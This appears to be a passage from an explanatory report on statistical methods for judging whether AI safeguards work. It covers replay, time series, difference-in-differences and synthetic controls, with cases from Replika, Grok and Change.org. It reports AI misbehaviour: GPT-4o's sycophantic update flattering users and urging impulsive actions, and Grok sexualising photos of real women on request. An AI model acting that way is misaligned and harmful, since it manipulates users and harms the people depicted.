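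An evaluator with both versions can also look for effects that nobody thought to measure at the time. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives the same prompts to a model before and after a change. One language model describes how the replies differ, and another tests that description on fresh replies that aren't labelled by version. When the researchers secretly gave one version a persona, the method identified it in every run, for all 36 personas they tried. Applied to a safeguard, the method might show that a model retrained to handle crises better had also become evasive about ordinary sadness.

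### Tools and users that can't be replayed

An agent's next step often depends on something outside the conversation, such as a web page, a database or a folder of code. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to replay an agent's task. The evaluator can feed the new model the recorded results of the original tool calls, or run the task again on live systems. Recorded results help little once the new model makes a call the old one didn't. Live systems will have changed since the original run, and an unsafe model could do real damage in them.

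Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original record of the task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. The third model chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since used simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A company could judge an old safeguard this way only if it had kept the code from that time as well as the conversation.

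Changes in users are harder to account for, because replay replaces one reply and keeps everything the user had written up to that point. In a long conversation, the user's fifth message responds to the model's fourth reply. If the old model joins April's conversations at that point, it continues a discussion that the new model has already steered, and may look safer than if it had handled the conversation from the start. The comparison would then understate the benefit of the retraining. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting average rates across ordinary traffic, so their result is weak evidence about a crisis that builds over weeks.

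Some safeguards work entirely by changing what users do. A reminder to take a break succeeds if the person closes the app, and an age limit succeeds if some conversations never take place. Replaying recorded conversations can't measure either effect.

### A public substitute

Only the company can replay its private conversations, but Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The estimates differed from the real production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better, compared with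 50% expected from guessing.

That is accurate enough to notice a large change but too rough to confirm a modest one. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the analysis with two more models and found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, such as lying about tool results. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, two-thirds of them with no more than two user messages. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

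The collection is old, but its conversations never change, which makes it useful for retrospective work. If an outsider gives the same conversations to every new release, changes in users can't explain any difference between releases. The outsider can also regrade the saved replies after the company has withdrawn the model.

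## What can be learned from one series of data over time?

An evaluator who can't use replay can still run an interrupted time series if there are weekly or monthly figures from before and after the change. This design compares the later figures with a projection of the earlier trend. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when researchers can't randomise.

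### Separating a jump from a trend

Suppose a chatbot gives 40 bad replies per 100,000 conversations in week one, and the rate falls by one each week until it reaches 33 in week eight. At the start of week nine the company adds a filter. The rate that week is 28, and it keeps falling by one a week until it reaches 21 in week sixteen.

The average rate fell by 12, from 36.5 in the first eight weeks to 24.5 in the next eight. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have gone from 32 to 25 over the second eight weeks, with an average of 28.5. Measured against that projection, the filter lowered the average by 4, and the earlier trend accounts for the other 8.

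The usual way to make this calculation is a regression with two connected parts, one for each side of the change:

Y_t = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X_t + β₃(T − T₀)X_t + e_t

Y_t is the rate in week t, and T is the number of that week. X_t is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, T₀ is the week of the change, and e_t is the difference between that week's rate and the line.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the example |
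|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Level of the line at week zero | 41 |
| β₁ | Weekly trend before the change | −1 |
| β₂ | Jump at the change | −4 |
| β₃ | Difference between the new slope and the old one | 0 |

The estimated effect k weeks after the change is β₂ + β₃k, which here is −4 every week.

The last term subtracts T₀ from T, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the filter had also steepened the decline, so that the rate went from 28 to 26 to 24. The equation above would give a jump of −4 and a slope change of −1. With T in place of (T − T₀), the same data would give a β₂ of +5, and a reader could conclude that the filter had at first raised the rate. But β₂ would then measure the gap between the two lines at week zero, before the filter existed. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini's *Corrigendum* (2020) supplied the form used here because the equation in their original tutorial could lead to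 wrong interpretations.

That tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (2016), also recommends deciding in advance what shape of effect to expect, a step it describes as essential but often omitted. The effect might be a jump, a change in slope, both, or a temporary change. An evaluator who chooses after seeing the data can pick the shape that makes the safeguard look most effective.

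Assuming the wrong shape can also hide a real change. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, applied a regression of this kind to 638,937 scientific abstracts to test whether academic writing changed course after ChatGPT's release. The word "delve" became much more common and then declined, and the regression found no significant change in the slope of its frequency. For this reason, they also projected each earlier trend through 2023 and 2024 and averaged the gap between the projected and observed values. A warning message that users heed for a month and then ignore would produce a similar temporary change in the data.

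### Noise, seasons and uncertain dates

Real figures also move by chance. If a grader read 100,000 of the invented chatbot's conversations each week, the 95% confidence interval for the jump would run from a fall of about 15 to a rise of about 7. The misleading before-and-after fall of 12 would be more than four times its standard error, so it would look far more certain than the correct estimate. With a million conversations a week, the interval for the jump would narrow to a fall of between 0.5 and 7.5.

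Those intervals assume that chance variation is independent from week to week. Often it isn't, because a news story or a faulty system prompt can raise the rate for several weeks in a row. This autocorrelation makes a series less informative than the same number of independent weeks would be. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.5 and halves with each further week of separation, sixty weeks of data estimate an average about as precisely as twenty independent weeks.

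Statisticians can test for autocorrelation and adjust for it. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures* (2026), a study of chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, found autocorrelation in its monthly data and used the Newey–West method, which corrects the standard errors without changing the estimates. When the city adopted a second vaccine dose, monthly cases immediately fell by 0.754 per 100,000 people (corrected 95% interval 0.105 to 1.403).

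Sixteen weeks of data can't reveal a yearly pattern. If students use a chatbot mainly in term time, a filter introduced at the start of the summer holidays will appear to have changed their conversations. The evaluator needs at least one earlier year of data, and preferably several, to estimate the seasonal pattern and remove it.

A safeguard can also affect the data before its official start date. Users who hear that a company will soon remove a feature may rush to use it, which raises the figures just before the change and makes the subsequent fall look larger than it should. Staff who tighten other rules while preparing a release have the opposite effect. The evaluator can exclude the affected weeks if someone recorded when the news got out and when the preparations began.

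Companies often release a change gradually, which can make a jump look like a slope. If the invented company had given the filter to another quarter of its users each week, the rate would have gone from 33 to 31, 29, 27 and 25 before returning to its old pace of decline. The evaluator can account for this by setting X_t to the share of users who have the filter (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and then 1), but needs to know that share for every week.

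An evaluator can catch several of these problems by repeating the analysis at placebo dates, when nothing is known to have changed. If 5 out of 50 placebo dates produce a jump of at least 4, a jump of 4 on the real date is weak evidence that the change had an effect. This check is particularly useful for chatbots, because their rates of misbehaviour can vary widely within a single release.

No adjustment of this kind can separate a safeguard's effect from the effect of something else that happened in the same week. Separating them requires a comparison with a group that the safeguard didn't reach, or with a synthetic control, which combines several such groups.

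### How much data a rare harm requires

Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations and a safeguard halves it. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the change (the power), using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If r₁ and r₂ are the rates before and after, the number of conversations needed in each period is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

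The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. With r₁ = 0.00001 and r₂ = 0.000005, n is about 4.7 million. The evaluator would expect about 47 harms in the first period and, if the safeguard works, about 24 in the second.

Detecting smaller effects takes much more data. To detect a fall of one fifth, the evaluator would need about 35 million conversations in each period. The formula assumes a steady rate before the change. If the evaluator also has to estimate a trend, the requirement is about four times as large, so detecting even the halving would take about 19 million conversations.

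A popular chatbot can have 4.7 million conversations in a day, but a human grader working through 10,000 a month would need 39 years to grade them. An automatic grader could grade them all, but because the harm is so rare, most of the conversations it flagged could be false alarms.

### When Replika removed erotic role-play

Replika is an app in which people talk to an AI companion, which many of them regard as a friend or partner. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The developer strengthened the app's age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, so companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject".

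De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika's forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used automatic classifiers to label their mood. After the update, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day and negative posts from 23 to 141 a day. Because posting increased overall, the share of negative posts is more informative than the count, and it rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts containing phrases from a list about mental health problems rose from 4 in total before the update to 63 after it, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

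The researchers compared the average day before the update with the average day after it, without fitting a trend line, and then did the same for two other dates. The negative share rose by 11 percentage points around 3 February 2023. It fell by one point around the same date in 2022, and by 4 points around 15 June 2023, when the company released an update called "Ask Replika". The rise was therefore not a regular February pattern or a reaction users have to every update. The researchers' tests treated each day as independent, but an angry discussion can last for days, so the reported certainty is too high. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise in negative posts per day.

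The removal of role-play, the stricter age checks and the news from Italy all came at the same time, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of removing role-play. The content of the posts helps identify the cause. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the classifier had labelled sad. In 65 the writer clearly expressed sadness, and in 60 the writer connected it to changes in Replika. They also read 100 posts about serious mental health effects, of which 34 explicitly described struggles and 32 attributed them to the changes. People can misjudge the causes of their own distress, but a coincidence of timing would not lead so many of them to name the same cause.

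Forum posts can't show how common the distress was. The posts came from 3,784 people, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users by the researchers' figures, and users who were content or had quietly left had little reason to write. The 0.65% is a share of posts, and one unhappy person can write several. The fourfold rise in posting also suggests that the people writing in February were partly different from those writing in January. Comparing the same people's posts before and after the date would have removed that problem.

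De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the forum data can't establish causation, and they also tested the idea with an experiment. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. On a scale of mourning from 0 to 100, those who imagined their companion turning cold averaged 51, compared with 8 for those who imagined it staying the same. When the company also offered the old companion back, the average after a cold turn was 39. Imagined grief may be a poor guide to real grief, but the result points in the same direction as the forum data.

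On 24 March 2023, Replika offered to restore role-play to users who had joined before February. If removing it caused the distress, distress should have eased among the users who got it back. The main forum analysis stops at the end of February, so it does not include this second test.

The removal probably hurt some users, but we can't tell from the study whether it was a mistake. Italy's regulator wanted to keep sexual content away from minors, and the forum posts don't show whether fewer minors saw it. A company that tracked only minors' exposure might have recorded the same change as a complete success.

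### When xAI restricted Grok's image tool

Replika made one abrupt change, and researchers had weeks of posts from before and after it. By contrast, the restrictions that xAI placed on its chatbot Grok in January 2026 came within a week of each other, during a scandal.

Grok has an account on X, the social network xAI owns. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the account posted the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, up to 8 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*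 (2026) estimated from a random sample that 65% of the images posted between 29 December and 8 January, about 3 million, were sexualised.

Both sets of totals stop just as the first restriction began. They show how fast the problem grew, but evaluating the restrictions also requires figures from afterwards. The best are in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief in which the European non-profit AI Forensics repeats one of its earlier measurements.

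| Date | What changed | What outsiders measured |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | — | 311,762 images |
| 25 December–1 January | — | 53% of 20,000 sampled images show people in minimal clothing |
| 31 December–8 January | Musk's post, then worldwide press coverage | More than 4.4 million images |
| 8–9 January | Grok's account makes images only for paying users | — |
| 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | — |
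| 13–14 January | — | Below 10% of images show minimal clothing |
| 14 January | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothes | — |

The share of revealing images fell from 53% to below 10%, which a drop in the number of users can't explain by itself. But the first restriction, a paywall, also changed who used the tool. Verified users, who pay, had made 22% of the images and now made virtually all of them. If 10% of verified users' images and 65% of everyone else's had been revealing before the paywall, the overall share would have been 53%. Shutting out everyone else would then have lowered it to 10% with no change in how Grok treated any request. AI Forensics could test this by reporting the pre-paywall share for verified users alone, which is not in its brief.

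Another pair of counts makes that explanation less likely, though one of them is second-hand. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour during a 24-hour period before the paywall, or 85% of Grok's output. A short news summary, The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, gives her later figures as roughly 1,500 an hour and 60%. If that is right, paying users were still getting many sexualised images soon after the paywall, and most of the fall in the share came later.

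An evaluator also shouldn't mix sources, because the four baselines used different definitions and covered different days. In late December and early January, the Times put the sexualised share at at least 41%, AI Forensics found 53% in minimal clothing, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated 65% and Oh 85%. Comparing Oh's 85% with AI Forensics' later figure would exaggerate the improvement.

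The dates are also a difficulty, because much of the fall seems to have come before X announced the second restriction. On 14 January, CP24 (2026) reported that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, had observed Grok answering fewer image requests, even from paying users, and toning some images down. xAI had probably begun changing the system before the announcement, so an evaluator who set T₀ at the announcement would count part of the effect as part of the earlier trend.

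A regression can include two interruptions. The chickenpox study included the second vaccine dose in July 2014 and the start of pandemic measures in January 2020, which were five and a half years apart. Grok's two restrictions were five or six days apart, which leaves too few daily figures to estimate a separate level and slope for each.

Press attention makes any projection from those days doubtful. It probably drew in curious users at first and may later have put others off, as governments opened investigations and Musk warned that people who made illegal content would face consequences. A line fitted to image output in the first week of January would keep rising, but a fad can collapse by itself. If output had returned to its level before Musk's post, it would have dropped by about 93% without any restriction.

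The blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia began a day or two before AI Forensics' second measurement. They would have reduced the number of images regardless of what xAI did, but they would have changed the share only if users in those countries asked for different kinds of images than users elsewhere. An evaluator who knew users' locations could drop both countries from the entire series.

A shift to Grok's separate app and website is harder to handle because counts of public posts miss it. Gold reports in *After 'Digital Undressing' Criticism, Elon Musk's Grok Limits Some Image Generation* that the paywall applied only to requests made to Grok's public account. Anyone could still use an "edit image" button on X or make images for free in the app. Conger and colleagues report that the second restriction did not cover the app or website either. If public images fell by 100,000 a day but users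 made 60,000 of them in the app instead, the true reduction would be 40,000. Even the images that moved would do somewhat less harm, since a private image does not appear under the victim's post for others to see.

Outsiders could not count what people made in private. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority, but there was no matching sample from before the restrictions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a direct test by Reuters reporters, who asked the chatbot to sexualise clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance, and the tests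 don't measure how many people were making such requests.

Later reports show that the problem continued after the restrictions, but they do not add data points to the series. An NBC News review found dozens of sexualised images of real women posted to X over a month, and the reporters may have missed others. In June, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) described a report that sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Those uses include much besides images of real people.

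The measures xAI took in January, announced and unannounced, very probably reduced the share of revealing images among those Grok's public account produced. Only the company has the data needed to work out how many images the measures prevented and which measure prevented the most. These data are the number of requests per hour, broken down by type of user, country and product, and the time of each change. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

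## What does a comparison group add?

A comparison group lets an evaluator account for other events in the same week, which isn't possible with a single series. The usual method is difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one that estimates causal effects without random assignment.

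### Subtracting one change from another

In another invented case, a chatbot company adds a safeguard to teenagers' accounts but not to adults'. A grader counts bad replies per 100,000 conversations in the month before and the month after.

| Accounts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers (safeguard) | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Adults (no safeguard) | 24 | 18 | −6 |

The estimated effect is the teenagers' change minus the adults' change:

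(20 − 30) − (18 − 24) = −4

The adults' fall of 6 is an estimate of the effect of everything else that changed, such as a better model that all users received. Subtracting it from the teenagers' starting rate of 30 gives an estimate of 24 for their rate without the safeguard. The observed rate was 20, which is 4 lower. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the teenagers' whole fall of 10 to the safeguard.

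Adults can differ from teenagers and still serve as the comparison group. If teenagers' conversations are always riskier, that difference exists both before and after the safeguard, so it cancels out when we compare the two groups' changes. A change that affects only one group, such as the start of school exams, would still affect the result.

The second group also adds its own sampling error. If each of the four rates were based on a million conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from a fall of about 10 to a rise of about 2. With ten million conversations each, it would run from a fall of about 6 to a fall of about 2.

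### Equal amounts or equal percentages

The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption: without the safeguard, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. In the notation of Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, where Y(0) is the outcome without the safeguard and the subscripts mark the two periods, this means:

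E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | teenagers] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | adults]

Nobody can check this equation directly, because the teenagers had the safeguard by the second period. Other assumptions are also reasonable. The adults' rate fell by 6, which was a quarter of its starting value. If the teenagers' rate would also have fallen by a quarter without the safeguard, their counterfactual rate is 22.5, and the safeguard lowered the rate by 2.5 instead of 4.

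The choice should depend on what caused the adults' improvement. If engineers fixed a fault that had added six bad replies to every 100,000 conversations, equal amounts make sense. If a new model avoids a quarter of the bad replies that the old one gave, equal percentages make sense. Older data can also help with the choice. If the rates three months earlier were 36 for teenagers and 30 for adults, both rates had since fallen by the same amount. If they were 40 and 32, both had fallen by the same percentage.

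The two answers would agree if both groups had started at the same rate, or if the adults' rate had not changed. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove a related result for outcomes measured on individuals. Parallel trends hold on every scale essentially only if treatment is as good as random, if outcomes without treatment are stable over time, or if the population is a mixture of two parts, one meeting the first condition and the other meeting the second. An evaluator without random assignment therefore has to justify the choice of scale as well as the choice of comparison group.

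Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the change. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often have too little data to detect a worrying difference, and that publishing only the analyses that pass can itself introduce bias. They describe an alternative, which is to calculate how much the estimated effect could change if the groups would not have moved in parallel without the safeguard. If the two groups' monthly changes never differed by more than 2 before the safeguard, and the evaluator assumes the same limit afterwards, the true effect lies between a fall of 2 and a fall of 6, before allowing for sampling error.

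### The comparisons that AI releases offer

Companies often give a safeguard to some users earlier than others, or never give it to some of them at all.

| Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Countries with and without the safeguard | News, laws and school terms differ between countries |
| Teenagers and adults | They bring different problems, and some teenagers use adult accounts |
| Free and paying users | People choose their tier and may switch because of the safeguard |
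| The company's app and its developer interface | Outside developers add their own instructions and serve different users |
| Early and late users in a gradual rollout | The company may have chosen the early users for a reason |
| A random holdback group | It may be too small to show an effect on rare harms |

Countries where a product is unavailable can serve as a comparison group. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compares Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, with four other sites. Two were its Russian and Chinese equivalents, chosen because ChatGPT was not officially available in either country. The other two were mathematics sites, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack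 Overflow fell by about 16% relative to the other four sites. Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. If they also stopped posting, the comparison understates ChatGPT's effect.

The developer interface lets outsiders run a model without the company's app, so it may lack safeguards that the company built into the app. A difference between the app and the interface could come from those safeguards or from who uses each product. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) avoided this problem by using only developer interfaces. It simulated 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots and added an instruction to protect a teenage user in about half of the conversations. This comparison isolates the effect of the instruction, but simulated conversations can't show how real teenagers respond to it.

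Random assignment deals with most of the weaknesses in the table. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) recruited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments and randomly assigned some to talk with a chatbot about it and others to a control group. Over the next month, no measure of behaviour differed significantly between the groups. Without the control group, any return to normal after a bad spell could have looked like an effect of the chatbot. A gradual rollout is almost as informative if the company randomizes the order, because users still waiting serve as a holdback group.

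### When groups get the safeguard at different times

With many groups and many months, researchers have usually replaced the subtraction with a regression:

Y_it = α_i + φ_t + βD_it + e_it

Each group i has its own baseline α_i, each month t has a shift φ_t that all groups share, and D_it is 1 once the group has the safeguard. With two groups and two months, β is exactly the difference-in-differences. It can go badly wrong when groups get the safeguard at different times and its effect grows, as in these invented rates of bad replies:

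| Country | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (safeguard from month 2) | 30 | 28 | 20 |
| B (safeguard from month 3) | 30 | 30 | 28 |
| C (no safeguard) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Without the safeguard, every rate would have stayed at 30. The safeguard lowers the rate by 2 in its first month and by 10 in its second. Yet the regression on countries A and B alone gives a β of +2, which wrongly suggests that the safeguard made replies worse.

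The regression reaches this figure by averaging two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, it compares A with B, which doesn't have the safeguard yet, and correctly gives −2. Between months 2 and 3, it uses A, which already has the safeguard, as the comparison group for B. Economists call this a forbidden comparison. B's rate fell by 2 while A's fell by 8, so the result is +6, because the regression treats the safeguard's growing benefit in A as a background trend.

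Callaway and Sant'Anna's *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018) repairs the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group and month. For a group that first gets the safeguard in month g, the effect in month t is:

ATT(g, t) = (the group's change from month g − 1 to month t) − (the change over the same months in groups still without the safeguard in month t)

The evaluator then averages these effects using explicit weights, for example in proportion to the number of users. In the example, country C provides a comparison for every effect. The effects are −2 and −10 in A and −2 in B, and their average is −4.7. The old regression, run on all three countries, gives only −2 because it puts no weight on A's third month. Without C, nobody could estimate either effect in month 3, because A and B both have the safeguard by then.

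Two studies measured how often this matters in practice. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Between 12.0% and 14.9% of comparisons changed sign, depending on which newer method was used, but he estimated only a 0.7% to 2.4% chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. The newer methods were also less precise. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, found more disagreement in business journals, where 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons changed sign. The business studies are closer to AI releases because they often concern company or platform decisions that took effect on a few dates over a short period. Their comparisons come from fewer than 30 papers, so a single paper can change the results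 considerably. Disagreement was more common when every group eventually received the change, which is a good reason to keep a small group without the safeguard until the evaluation ends.

### When the safeguard affects the comparison group

All of these methods assume that a safeguard for one group doesn't affect the other group's outcome. But some teenagers might dislike their safeguard and open accounts as adults. If their conversations raised the adults' final rate from 18 to 19, the adults' rate would have fallen by only 5, and the estimated effect would grow from 4 to 5. The safeguard would look more effective because it had pushed risky conversations into the comparison group. The estimate can also be too low. If staff learned from the teenagers' safeguard and tightened the adults' filter too, lowering the adults' rate to 16, the estimate would shrink to 2.

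An evaluator can reduce the first error by grouping people according to the account they had before the safeguard and following them wherever they go within the product. This works only if the company can link a person's old account to the new one. The company will usually lose track of users who leave for a competitor, so an evaluator needs outside data to count the harm those users encounter there.

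### An AI writing tool reaches Australia late

The petition website Change.org provides a real example of a comparison between countries, although it introduced a new feature rather than a safeguard. In October 2023 it gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts petitions with an OpenAI model. Australian users got the tool eleven weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million public petitions and used Australia as the comparison group.

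The tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, or 49%, relative to Australia, and made petitions more alike. Independent raters also judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, so an evaluation of the text alone would have rated the tool a success. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3.

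The researchers had to leave out a good deal of data. Change.org had tested the tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch. That period could have provided the best evidence, but the researchers excluded it because they didn't know which users had access, or even what share of them did. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends differed too much from those of the other countries for the main analysis. For the number of people writing petitions, even Australia's trend didn't match, so Corpus and colleagues relied on a forecast instead and found no clear change.

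Australia was therefore the only country in the main comparison group. An election or a national controversy there during those eleven weeks would have looked like an effect of the tool in the other three countries. The published intervals probably understate this risk, because the main analysis bases them on variation between months. Roth and colleagues advise basing them on the units that separately received or missed the change. Here those units are countries, and standard methods work poorly with so few. Corpus and colleagues report that the findings held in a check based on countries and in another that added New Zealand and India. The effect on length is large enough to believe despite these problems. The evidence on comments gives good reason to doubt a big improvement, but it is too weak to conclude that the tool did harm.

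### Deepfake forums after a law and a closure

Sometimes no single group follows a similar path to the one under study, but a mixture of groups does. A synthetic control is a weighted average of unaffected groups:

Ŷ_t = w₁Y₁t + w₂Y₂t + … + w_JY_Jt

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The evaluator chooses them so that the weighted average matches the affected group as closely as possible before the change, then uses the same weights afterwards to estimate the counterfactual. For example, an affected group has rates of 30, 28 and 29 in the three months before the change. One unaffected group has rates of 36, 32 and 34, and another stays at 24. Neither is a good match alone, but weighting them equally gives exactly 30, 28 and 29. If their rates after the change are 30 and 22, the estimated counterfactual is 26.

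Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, applied this method to sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing such images and requires platforms to remove them on request, and which the president had already indicated he would sign. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, announced its closure after a service provider dropped it. The researchers studied three other sites, the anonymous forum 4chan and two they did not name. They built synthetic controls for the sections devoted or closely related to deepfakes, using other pornographic sections of the same site.

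| Series | Average weekly gap after 28 April | Placebo p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors to that tag | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 |
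| 4chan, posts in the request section | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The p-values come from placebo tests. The researchers treated each comparison section in turn as if it were the affected one, built a synthetic control for it, and measured how much worse the match became after 28 April. In five of the seven series, the real section diverged more than every placebo. On 4chan only ten sections were available, so the p-value could not fall below 1 in 10, however large the increase was. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count a p-value of 1 in 10 as significant.

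Activity in five series therefore rose well above the synthetic control, and none fell significantly below it. The researchers conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved the activity elsewhere. They treat the two events as one because a week is too short to separate their effects.

The evidence that the events caused the rise is weaker. On Website A, posting had already begun to diverge from the comparison group in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Some users may have anticipated the law or responded to a 16 March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, but neither explanation is easy to test. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April and was still recovering when the House voted. Website B had only recently introduced its "AI-generated" tag, so people may have been labelling more AI-generated images without posting more of them.

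AI image tools were also spreading quickly, which would make deepfake sections grow faster than other pornography with or without a law. A synthetic control built from the other sections would not account for this. Displacement from MrDeepfakes is also an incomplete explanation for a rise this large. That site had 48,734 posts over roughly seven years, or about 134 a week on average, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. MrDeepfakes was probably busier than average near the end, but it would have needed more than five times its average activity to supply the whole gain on Website A.

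The study is good evidence that activity on these three sites did not collapse in the five months after the vote. It can't establish whether the vote increased or reduced the total amount of this material, because much of it may circulate in places nobody counted.

### A randomised test that missed sycophancy

OpenAI released a harmful update to GPT-4o in April 2025 even though it had tested the update using random assignment, the best source of a comparison group. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

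Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test comparing a small number of users who received the new model with users of the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

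The A/B test may well have measured approval correctly, but people often approve of flattery, so a more sycophantic model could score better on the outcomes OpenAI was watching. A larger test would only have measured the same approval more precisely. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to reveal the problem. The update had also added users' ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

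A test of the same size could probably have caught the sycophancy by measuring a different outcome. The sycophancy was noticeable enough to force a withdrawal within days, so it must have been far more common than a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A grader could have looked for it by comparing a few thousand replies from each group. OpenAI could still make that comparison if it kept those conversations and a record of which model wrote each reply.

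## What can outsiders find out without access to logs?

Outsiders usually can't look up which version of a model wrote a reply. They can count what a chatbot posts in public, as researchers did with Grok, or replay conversations from an old public collection such as WildChat, but neither method can test a safeguard that depends on the user's age or account settings. To test that kind, an outsider can open accounts, pose as the kind of user the safeguard should protect, and send the same messages before and after the safeguard takes effect.

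The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. The institute's testers had spent weeks using ChatGPT through accounts registered to teenagers when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The product is a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features, not a separate app or model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users get it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18.

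The testers worked from 13 July to 17 August and again from 25 August to 28 September, after checking that their accounts had the new mode. They sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period.

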